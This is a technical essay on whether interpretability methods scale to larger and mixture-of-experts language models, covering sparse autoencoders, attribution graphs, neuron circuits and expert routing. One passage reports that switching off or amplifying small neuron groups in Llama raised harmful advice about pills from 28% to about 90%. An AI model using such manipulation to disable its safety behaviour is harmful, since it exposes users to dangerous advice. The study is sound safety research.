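Unlike with splitting, there is a direct comparison across model sizes here, and the result is discouraging. The random networks scored worse than the trained ones at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear gap in their one-layer model, so a check that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

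One reason may be that text is already sparse. A rare word such as "serendipitous" is absent from most sentences, and a random network can pass along a distinct signal for it without having learned anything. Entries in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they represented something more abstract. The description score doesn't reflect this difference because "the word serendipitous" accurately describes an entry that responds only to that word.

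Heap and colleagues mainly show that a high average description score is weak evidence, especially for larger models. They don't conclude that dictionaries for trained models are meaningless. Experiments that change an entry and observe the effect, like the one with the addition entry in Claude 3 Sonnet, are more convincing than such scores.

Testing entries without descriptions doesn't solve the problem. In Paulo and Belrose's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people saw five pieces of text and were asked to pick the one that didn't activate a given entry. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the 56 entries and under 30% on one in seven. But an entry for a single word would also do well on this test, and all the entries came from a model with only 135 million parameters.

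### Newer open releases

The largest open collections cover many layers, but each dictionary is much smaller than the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of its dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 entries, and four layers of each model also have versions with up to a million. The sizes are the same for the smallest and largest models, although the evidence from GPT-4 and Qwen3 suggests that the largest model needs larger dictionaries.

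DeepMind's interpretability team mentions in its post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven models, including a dense model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion. Its dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 entries. When one model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the researchers found a highly active Chinese-language entry, and suppressing it removed the Chinese.

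Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its dictionaries also cover the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, while Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream.

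The accuracy of these collections is hard to compare because a few activation vectors, often those for the first token of a text, are extremely large. If 99 vectors have a squared length of 1 and one has a squared length of 10,000, a dictionary that reproduced only the large one would explain about 99% of the total squared length. The Qwen Team left such vectors out of training, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the team didn't specify the exact threshold.

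### Cost relative to the model

Cost depends on whether researchers want a dictionary of a fixed relative size or one that captures nearly everything. The Qwen Team made its dictionaries for dense models 16 times as wide as the residual stream. Each entry needs one list of weights for the encoder and another for the decoder, so the total number of parameters is easy to estimate:

| Model | Layers | Entries per layer | Parameters in one full set | Relative to the model |
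|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 32,768 | 3.8 billion | 2.2 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 65,536 | 19 billion | 2.4 times |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 81,920 | 54 billion | 2.0 times |

A full set of dictionaries is therefore about twice as large as the model it describes, and this ratio hardly changes with model size. Training the dictionaries can still take much less computing power than training the model, because they need far fewer tokens. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the first Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 models, took about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B.

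Saved activations also take up a lot of storage. The first Gemma Scope required about 20 pebibytes of them, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much. Koriagin and colleagues estimate that reusing a well-chosen sample of activations could cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss of quality.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training the model had. They called this untenable and proposed designs that need less computing power, such as splitting the autoencoder into experts so that only part of it runs on each token.

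## How much of a larger model must be read to explain one answer?

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to process each token, but a larger number of them. Explaining one answer takes far fewer neurons, and researchers have traced some short answers to a few hundred. But most of this work covers single models and short prompts, so it's much less clear how the size of an explanation grows with the size of the model.

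### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Researchers may be able to ignore neurons that are barely active on a token. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the router chooses experts with a total of 4,096 neurons for each token. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active neurons and switched off the other 92%, loss rose by only 2.9%.

Loss measures how little probability the model gives to the token that comes next. If the loss is normally 2, a rise of 2.9% takes it to 2.058. A correct token that had a probability of 50% would typically drop to about 47%. The average change is small, but the probability of a few tokens could fall much further.

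The test also left untouched each layer's shared expert, which processes every token. In November 2026, inneratom-ai, a new research group that publishes under a pseudonym, calculated that, counting the shared expert, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. If the shared expert has 512 neurons, this is (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512). The group then ranked all the neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could be removed too. The model needed 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, to stay within the same rise in loss.

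### A smaller share but a larger number

To look for a trend, inneratom-ai fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense. In all four dense families, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The number still rose, because the models gained neurons faster than the share fell. Gemma 3 covers the widest range:

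| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Large model relative to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | 37,000 | 1.33 million | 36 times |
| Share needed on each token | 37.9% | 21.5% | 0.57 times |
| Number needed on each token | 14,000 | 286,000 | 20.5 times |

The other families covered narrower ranges, so the last column below scales each family's rise to a tenfold increase in parameters, assuming the number of neurons needed follows a power law between its smallest and largest model.

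| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 3.7 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |

The number of neurons needed to explain an answer clearly depends on more than model size. It is higher for the Granite model with 2 billion parameters than for the OLMo model with 7 billion. The number rises with size in all four families, which is fairly good evidence of a general trend, but the rise per tenfold increase in size varies so much between families that no single rate can be applied to a much larger model.

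Part of the rise may come from how the test works. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase in loss allows them less damage in absolute terms. That increase is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This stricter standard alone may mean that the larger model needs more neurons.

The test also ranks neurons by how active they are, which is not quite the same as how much they matter. A moderately active neuron with a long output vector can add more to the residual stream than a strongly active one with a short output vector. A better ranking would probably reduce the number of neurons needed in every model, though it might not change the trend.

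Dravid and colleagues studied neurons that recur across models. If the number of these shared neurons in Gemma 3 grew with an exponent of 0.6, it would rise about ninefold over this range, while the number of neurons needed on each token rises twentyfold. Larger models would then probably depend more on neurons without counterparts in other models, which Dravid and colleagues think stay mixed. This is only a guess, because they didn't study Gemma.

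Reading 286,000 neurons to explain one token would take about 4,800 hours at a minute each, or more than two years of full-time work. Researchers can write a neuron's description once and reuse it, and an AI model can look up the descriptions, but together they would still be far too long for a person to take in.

Most questions about a model are narrower than this test, which requires the neurons it keeps to preserve the model's predictions about everything that might come next, including grammar, punctuation and style. Someone who asks why a model answered "Austin" instead of "Dallas" needs to examine only the parts that made that difference.

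### An early attempt on a large model

Researchers had traced circuits mainly in very small models before *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on Chinchilla. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study against detailed interpretability. It examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the correct answer to the matching letter.

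Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a feed-forward block, for a total of 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter. Forty-five of them, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

The researchers then paired up questions and copied the activations of these 45 components from the first question into the model's processing of the second. The model mostly chose the correct letter for the first question. So under 1% of the components were enough to control the choice, and the standard tools for finding them worked on a large model without much trouble.

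But 45 components are a lot more to read than 45 neurons, because each of the 13 feed-forward blocks contains tens of thousands of neurons, which the study didn't examine individually. The 45 components also cover only the last stage of the computation. Lieberum and colleagues had only preliminary evidence about the earlier stages, and they left out how the model retrieves the knowledge needed to answer the question.

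It was also hard to say what the components did. The most interesting heads attended to the letter of the correct answer and copied it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting their performance on ordinary questions. They thought these dimensions might represent an item's position in a list, so that a head attended to, say, the second item.

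To test this, they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters. The compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, though they should have worked just as well if the explanation were complete. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the heads didn't seem to contribute, although Chinchilla did poorly with these labels anyway. The heads seem to represent partly a place in a list and partly the particular letters.

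Lieberum and colleagues couldn't have repeated the study on a smaller Chinchilla model, because the smaller ones couldn't do the task. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters got 25% and 26% right when they had to choose a letter, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model got 68%. Comparing models of different sizes requires a task they can all do, and small models often lack the abilities that people most want to understand in large ones.

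### How an attribution graph works

Two years later, researchers at Anthropic replaced whole heads and blocks with much finer units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at one output token from one prompt. The researchers developed the method on a small 18-layer model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

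They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the feed-forward blocks' outputs instead of reproducing its input. Its entries can therefore substitute for the blocks' computation. Each entry, which Ameisen and colleagues call a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

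The researchers build a replacement model by swapping the feed-forward blocks for the transcoder. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. To study a prompt more closely, the researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original blocks' output, and they fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, although it may compute that output differently.

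With attention fixed, each feature affects later ones in a simple way:

contribution of *s* to *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of feature *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature *t*. The total input to *t* is the sum of the contributions it receives. Suppose a feature for Texas receives 3 from a feature for Dallas, 1 from a feature for states and −0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 3.5, mostly from the Dallas feature. The graph contains all the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, joined by these contributions.

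Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, which together explain 20% less of the behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

A person then labels the features and groups those with the same role. When the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital". Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

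Finally, the researchers change the activity of a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. To add 36 and 59, Haiku seems to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph correctly showed that the paths were separate, but it wasn't accurate enough to predict every result.

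At the time, the method gave Anthropic's researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one word instead of another, because the method holds attention fixed, and they can't explain the error terms.

The transcoder itself gets larger as models get deeper, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every later layer it can write to. In a model with 17 feed-forward layers, each feature needs an average of 9 vectors, and with 80 layers it would need about 40. If the number of features per layer stays the same, doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of output vectors. Ameisen and colleagues point out that researchers can use a simpler transcoder or plain neurons instead.

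### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues took the second option and traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured all the neurons' contributions with one backward pass through the model, a calculation that shows how a small change to each neuron would affect the output. The more common method needed ten passes in their experiments and found less accurate circuits.

Earlier comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, which mixes all its neurons together. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from that output.

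About 200 of the model's about 459,000 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are". By comparison, inneratom-ai found that Granite 8B, a model of similar size, needed 170,000 neurons on each token to keep its predictions nearly intact.

These two figures are so far apart because the tests measure different things. Faithfulness here depends only on the difference between the singular and plural verb, and the average values of the neurons outside the circuit still supply much of the information the sentences share, such as that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons therefore explain why the model ranked "are" above "is", but not everything it did to produce a verb.

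A circuit can also have few neurons but many connections. Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce just over 80% of the behaviour.

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, usually in a way that fit the group's label. For instance, suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states.

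The six groups match the ones Anthropic found in a different model with a different method, which is good evidence that the steps are real. But a person chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the circuit looks tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A fixed threshold like theirs could also mislead anyone comparing models of different sizes. Suppose a small model spreads a step over 50 neurons that each contribute 1% of the score, and a larger one spreads it over 500 that each contribute 0.1%. If the threshold kept all 50 but excluded all 500, the larger model's circuit would look smaller only because more of it was missing. To find out whether circuits grow with model size, researchers would have to set the same faithfulness target for each model and count how many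 neurons it needs to reach it.

### Replacing the human reader

The hours of human work needed for each prompt were a serious obstacle in 2025, but AI models can now do much of that work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically traces a circuit, groups its neurons and writes the labels. It groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and push the output in the same direction, although a researcher still chooses the number of groups.

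The system's descriptions compare well with an expert's. Another AI model used each description to predict what a group of neurons responded to and how it affected the output. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the predictions from both sets of descriptions had an average correlation of about 0.78 with the groups' actual responses to the prompt. For effects on the output, the system's descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. However, the system had an advantage because its descriptions were the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same score.

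The labels also held up when Arora and colleagues switched groups off. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect, which might mean they don't matter much or that other neurons can compensate for them.

The researchers then used the system on a prompt that can get Llama to give harmful advice about taking pills. It found a group of 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" and seemed to steer the model towards a safe reply. When they switched this group off, the share of harmful replies rose from 28% to 88%, though more replies also became incoherent. A second group, of 23 neurons, responded to "ridiculous", which the user had called the model's earlier advice. Doubling this group's activity raised the share of harmful replies to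 90%. These useful findings came from a small part of the model, and no person had to read the neurons one by one.

So the hours people spend on each prompt are a poor guide to how much human work explanations will take in the future. If AI models write the explanations, people mainly have to check them, and experiments like these can do part of the checking.

### Long reasoning and agents

Researchers have measured how the number of neurons needed per token grows across four families of dense models, and how much work it took to explain short prompts. But frontier models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and agents can take many steps while they read files and use other programs. Estimates of the effort needed to explain these longer tasks are mostly extrapolation.

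For example, one can calculate how quickly an unpruned attribution graph might grow with the length of the text. Ameisen and colleagues found roughly a hundred active features per token. If any two features could be connected, the number of possible connections would grow with the square of the length:

| Tokens in the text | Active features | Possible connections, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 2 million |
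| 200 | 20,000 | 200 million |
| 20,000 | 2 million | 2 trillion |

This is an upper limit, since a feature can affect only later layers and can't affect earlier tokens. Most of the connections would also be too weak to matter. If the important part of the graph stays small, a long text might need more computing power to trace but hardly any more reading. Nobody can tell from short prompts whether that part stays small.

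Some evidence suggests that researchers can't reduce the work of explaining an answer just by ignoring distant text. In ADAG, Arora and colleagues checked how much of a neuron's activity in Llama came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens were enough to explain neurons in the first three layers, but became less and less adequate in later layers. The passages had at most 128 tokens, so the test doesn't show how far back a neuron's dependence extends in a text thousands of words long.

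An attribution graph also explains only one output token. If a reasoning trace has 10,000 tokens and each graph takes three hours to understand, reading a graph for every token would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. But most of the tokens are routine, so there is little reason to graph them all. Written reasoning can also make tracing easier. If a model writes that Dallas is in Texas before it answers, and relies on what it wrote, the graph for "Austin" can start from the written word "Texas".

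It is harder to know where to stop tracing when the model is an agent. A graph ends at the tokens in the model's context, many of which the agent wrote earlier or received after an earlier action. To explain why an agent deleted a file, a researcher might trace the command back to a sentence in the agent's plan, then trace that sentence to something the agent had read. If each graph leads to three earlier tokens that need explaining, going back four steps takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 graphs.

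Extrapolating the neuron counts to frontier models is also risky. If the trend between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models continued, a dense model with ten times as many neurons as the largest would need about 2 million on each token, about seven times as many as the largest needs. The slower rise in Granite suggests a much lower number. In mixture-of-experts models, the router also limits how many neurons can be active. As testingthewaters points out about Goodfire's results, outsiders don't know whether findings from open models apply to companies' private architectures.

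Researchers can avoid most of this work if they know which token to explain. The study of harmful advice traced only one position in each prompt, the one immediately before the model's reply. If an agent has been working for hours, finding the step that led to a bad action may take longer than tracing it.

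## Does expert routing make a model easier or harder to read?

Neurons inside experts look easier to interpret than neurons in dense models, but it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves and how much from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. Whole experts are harder to summarize. For most experts, researchers can name something the expert does, but an accurate description of when the router picks it usually has to list several unrelated conditions.

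### How the router chooses

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with *N* smaller ones, the experts. The router has a learned list of weights, *r*ᵢ, for each expert, and scores expert *i* by how well those weights match the token's incoming vector *x*:

*s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ · *x*

The layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores. It converts their scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

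*g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ), summed over the chosen experts

The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*)

Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token, and gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. It runs the first two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and skips the others. Details vary between models, and some calculate the weights over all the experts before dropping the low scorers.

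Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then get most of the training. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, often by adding a penalty to the training loss. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard version:

penalty = α*N* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and an even spread, the penalty before multiplying by α is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, it is 4. The penalty doesn't depend on what the tokens are about.

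### Why routing could help or hurt

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several of these studies use, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, and each layer runs eight of them per token. That allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in a single layer, too many for anyone to study them all.

Because the layer adds up its experts' outputs, researchers can measure each expert's contribution separately and don't have to study every combination of experts. Dense layers have even more possible patterns of activity, since 10,000 neurons that are each either on or off can form 2^10,000 patterns.

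The number of neurons is a more practical problem. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, and the whole model has 4.7 million. Qwen3-4B, a dense model that uses a similar number of parameters per token, has about 350,000. Describing every neuron would take 13 times as many descriptions for Qwen3-30B-A3B, although most of its neurons are idle on any one token.

Routing could make a model easier to read because each expert receives less varied input. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes one token in 16 on average. If those tokens are related, its neurons have fewer kinds of input to distinguish.

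Less varied input could also reduce superposition, which works best when features are rarely active. If a feature is active on 1% of all tokens, and the router sends all of those to one expert that handles a sixteenth of the total, the feature is active on 16% of that expert's tokens. It would then interfere much more often with any features it overlapped.

### A toy model with experts

Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by adding experts to Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, which compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. They compared a dense network that had 20 dimensions for 100 features with networks that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension, so they had less superposition. The share of experts in use stayed roughly the same, so the difference came mainly from the number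 of experts.

Another experiment used 20 features. A dense network with six dimensions stored ten of them, while three experts, with two dimensions each, stored eight. Features in the same expert could still overlap, but features in different experts couldn't interfere with each other.

The dense networks recovered the features more accurately because superposition let them store more, but the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. At the same total size, then, toy networks with few experts represented features more cleanly but somewhat less accurately. Developers of real models face a different choice, since adding experts lets them increase the total size without using more parameters per token.

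Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean that a network has less superposition, not that each neuron represents one feature. An expert can store features at right angles and still spread each one over several neurons, as with the two features rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Researchers need to test individual neurons to show that routing makes them readable.

### Probing neurons inside experts

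In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) ran such a test on 12 language models, half of them dense. They trained probes for 58 concepts, including parts of speech, kinds of computer code, and elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. As in Gurnee and colleagues' study, they limited each probe to a few neurons, here from 1 to 64, to measure how concentrated each concept is.

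The comparison used the best probe for each concept, taken from any layer of a dense model or from any expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. Probes on experts often scored close to the maximum with one neuron. Probes on dense models scored lower, especially with one neuron, and improved as they used more neurons.

Total size doesn't explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, clearly beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family.

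The neurons also looked clearer in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of them, scored higher than the dense models but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth. Developers are building models with more experts and using a smaller share of them, so Herbst and colleagues expect models to become easier to read as a side effect.

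However, the models differ in other ways that could affect the scores:

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Neurons per expert | Experts in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 (25%) | 14,336 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 (12.5%) | 2,880 | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 (12.5%) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 (6.25%) | 768 | 6,144 |

Keeping only the best expert's score favours models with many experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 24 times as many experts as Mixtral, and each is tested on fewer tokens. The researchers started with 5,000 tokens per concept, so an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310, and its probe would be scored on about 80 of those. When thousands of probes are scored on such small samples, some will do well by luck, which could account for part of the trend.

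The number of neurons to search also affects comparisons with dense models. OLMoE is similar in total size to the dense model OLMo-7B, but it has about a million neurons to search, compared with about 350,000 in OLMo-7B.

Like Gurnee and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues looked for the best neuron for each concept. Their result suggests that mixture-of-experts models have very clear neurons for many simple concepts, but not that a typical neuron is clear.

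### How much does the router's sorting explain?

A more fundamental objection is that Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each expert's probes only on tokens the router had sent to that expert, so, as they acknowledge, the router had already acted as a coarse filter.

In a dense model, a neuron that responds to the word "for" in both program loops and ordinary prose would be a poor detector of loops. If the router sends an expert only code, the same neuron inside that expert would look like a good loop detector, although the neuron itself hasn't changed.

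Filtering can also raise a probe's score regardless of what the neurons encode. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts that the concept is present gets an F1 score of 0.95.

inneratom-ai checked how much sorting can do by itself. The group found that neurons inside experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, it ignored the router and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar vectors together. The neurons looked almost as selective.

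In those two models, much of the apparent clarity comes from looking at similar tokens together, which doesn't require a router. Researchers might get some of the same benefit in dense models by grouping tokens and describing each neuron separately within each group. This would also fit Cammarata's impression that neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly alike.

The check measures selectivity for particular tokens, which isn't the same as the concept scores that Herbst and colleagues measured. inneratom-ai also hasn't run it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Tigges and colleagues studied, in which the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

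The router's filtering of tokens may not be a problem for someone who only wants to know what a neuron does. A neuron inside an expert affects the output only when the router selects that expert, so its behaviour on other tokens makes no difference to the model. But a description such as "detects loops" is complete only if the reader also knows which tokens reach the expert, so some of the difficulty of explaining the neuron becomes the difficulty of explaining the router.

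### Naming an expert's job

If experts had functions that people could name, researchers could start by describing experts instead of neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and 4.7 million neurons, so there would be far fewer descriptions to write and read.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts have specific jobs. Some found that experts specialise in subjects such as biology or code, and others that the router responds mainly to particular tokens or to syntax. Herbst and colleagues think both views are incomplete, and describe experts as "task experts" that carry out narrow operations such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

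To label an expert, the researchers collected the 20 passages where its weighted output was largest and the words that this output promoted. An AI model used these to write a one-sentence label. Another model used the label to separate ten new passages that strongly activated the expert from ten that activated other experts in the same layer. Most labels scored above 0.8 on this test. One expert in OLMoE completed chemical names, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

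An AI model then wrote sentences to fit the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and measured which experts raised the score of the expected word. The labelled expert was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer, and often the largest. This is better evidence than the label scores, because the sentences were new and the test measured an effect on the output. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert idle 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert chosen at random would be idle 87.5% of the time.

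Labels based on the passages an expert responds to most strongly can also be too narrow. One OLMoE expert was labeled "achievement and overcoming verbs" because words such as "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in its top passages, but it responded to all kinds of verbs in certain grammatical positions. The expert did respond to every passage the label picked out, but the label missed 90% of the passages the expert responded to.

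### Tracing what each expert writes

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, looked at more than an expert's strongest passages. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with about a million entries, on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A mixture-of-experts layer adds up its experts' outputs, so the activation of a dictionary entry divides exactly into a contribution from each expert:

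*f*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ + Σ *g*ⱼ(*e*ᵢ · *E*ⱼ(*x*))

Here *e*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the entry's encoder weights and offset. If one expert contributes 4 to an entry, another contributes 1 and the rest contribute nothing, their shares are 80% and 20%. The researchers averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens and matched each entry with every expert that supplied at least a fifth of its activation.

Between 57% and 62% of the entries in each layer matched exactly one expert, and at least 85% matched one or two. The router's weights alone don't explain this. At layer 30, the expert with the largest weight had 23% of the total on average, but the largest contributor to an entry supplied 51% of its activation.

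GPT-5.5 then judged how many of an expert's entries fitted a theme:

| Expert at layer 30 | Theme | Share of its entries | Share of other experts' entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These themes are much narrower than "code" or "mathematics", which may be why studies that used broad subjects missed them. Of the 128 experts in the layer, 36 had no subject and dealt mainly with things such as punctuation, document structure, particular languages or names.

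Not every expert was this specialized. Expert 72 covered algorithms as well as exercise and health. Zhuo and colleagues counted every entry equally, however often it was active, so 86.7% is the share of expert 50's entries that concern Java, not the share of its tokens. If the router spread tokens evenly, expert 50 would process one token in 16. Java probably makes up much less of the text than that, so many of the expert's tokens would have to come from other text.

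The analysis covers one model and depends on autoencoders, which can split or absorb features. But it shows that an expert can have a recognisable main theme at a finer level than the subjects people usually test.

### Routing follows the residual stream

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, are more sceptical. They point out that the router only compares the incoming vector with a fixed set of weights. The difference between two tokens' scores for an expert is therefore

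*r*ᵢ · *x* − *r*ᵢ · *x*′ = *r*ᵢ · (*x* − *x*′)

If two tokens have similar vectors, the router will score the experts similarly for both and tend to choose the same ones. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in five models. Experts seem to specialise in a subject because the model already gives tokens from that subject similar vectors.

Very different vectors can get the same experts, because most directions in the stream don't affect the router's scores. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, the stream has 2,816 dimensions and each layer's router calculates 128 scores, so a vector can change in at least 2,688 independent directions without changing any score. Knowing which experts the router chose therefore reveals only a little about the vector.

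Wang and colleagues conclude that expert specialisation is at least as hard to understand as the geometry of the residual stream. That is a good reason to doubt that the router provides a simple summary of the model. But researchers have to understand the residual stream in dense models too, and tools that read it can help explain the router.

They also tested whether similar content leads to similar routing. They took 60 AI models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and compared which experts three mixture-of-experts models used for each solution. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in at least one. Two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common would have an overlap of 15/25, or 60%.

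Routing overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same problem, and by about the same amount between one model's solutions to different problems. It overlapped much more between two attempts at the same problem by the same model. The way a solution is written therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the problem it solves.

This counts against the idea that experts follow the meaning of a text, but it doesn't contradict the finding of a geometry expert. All the texts were mathematical solutions, so they would share any general mathematics experts. Which punctuation or document structure experts they used would also depend on who wrote the solution.

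Studying only the prompt can also give a misleading picture of routing. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts. The routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, loss on several kinds of prompt rose by less than 10%, but loss on the model's answers rose substantially. Someone who studied only the prompts might have concluded that the other 20 experts did nothing useful.

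### Several jobs in one expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find which features of a token lead the router to select a given expert. For each expert in one layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection. An AI model described these features, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

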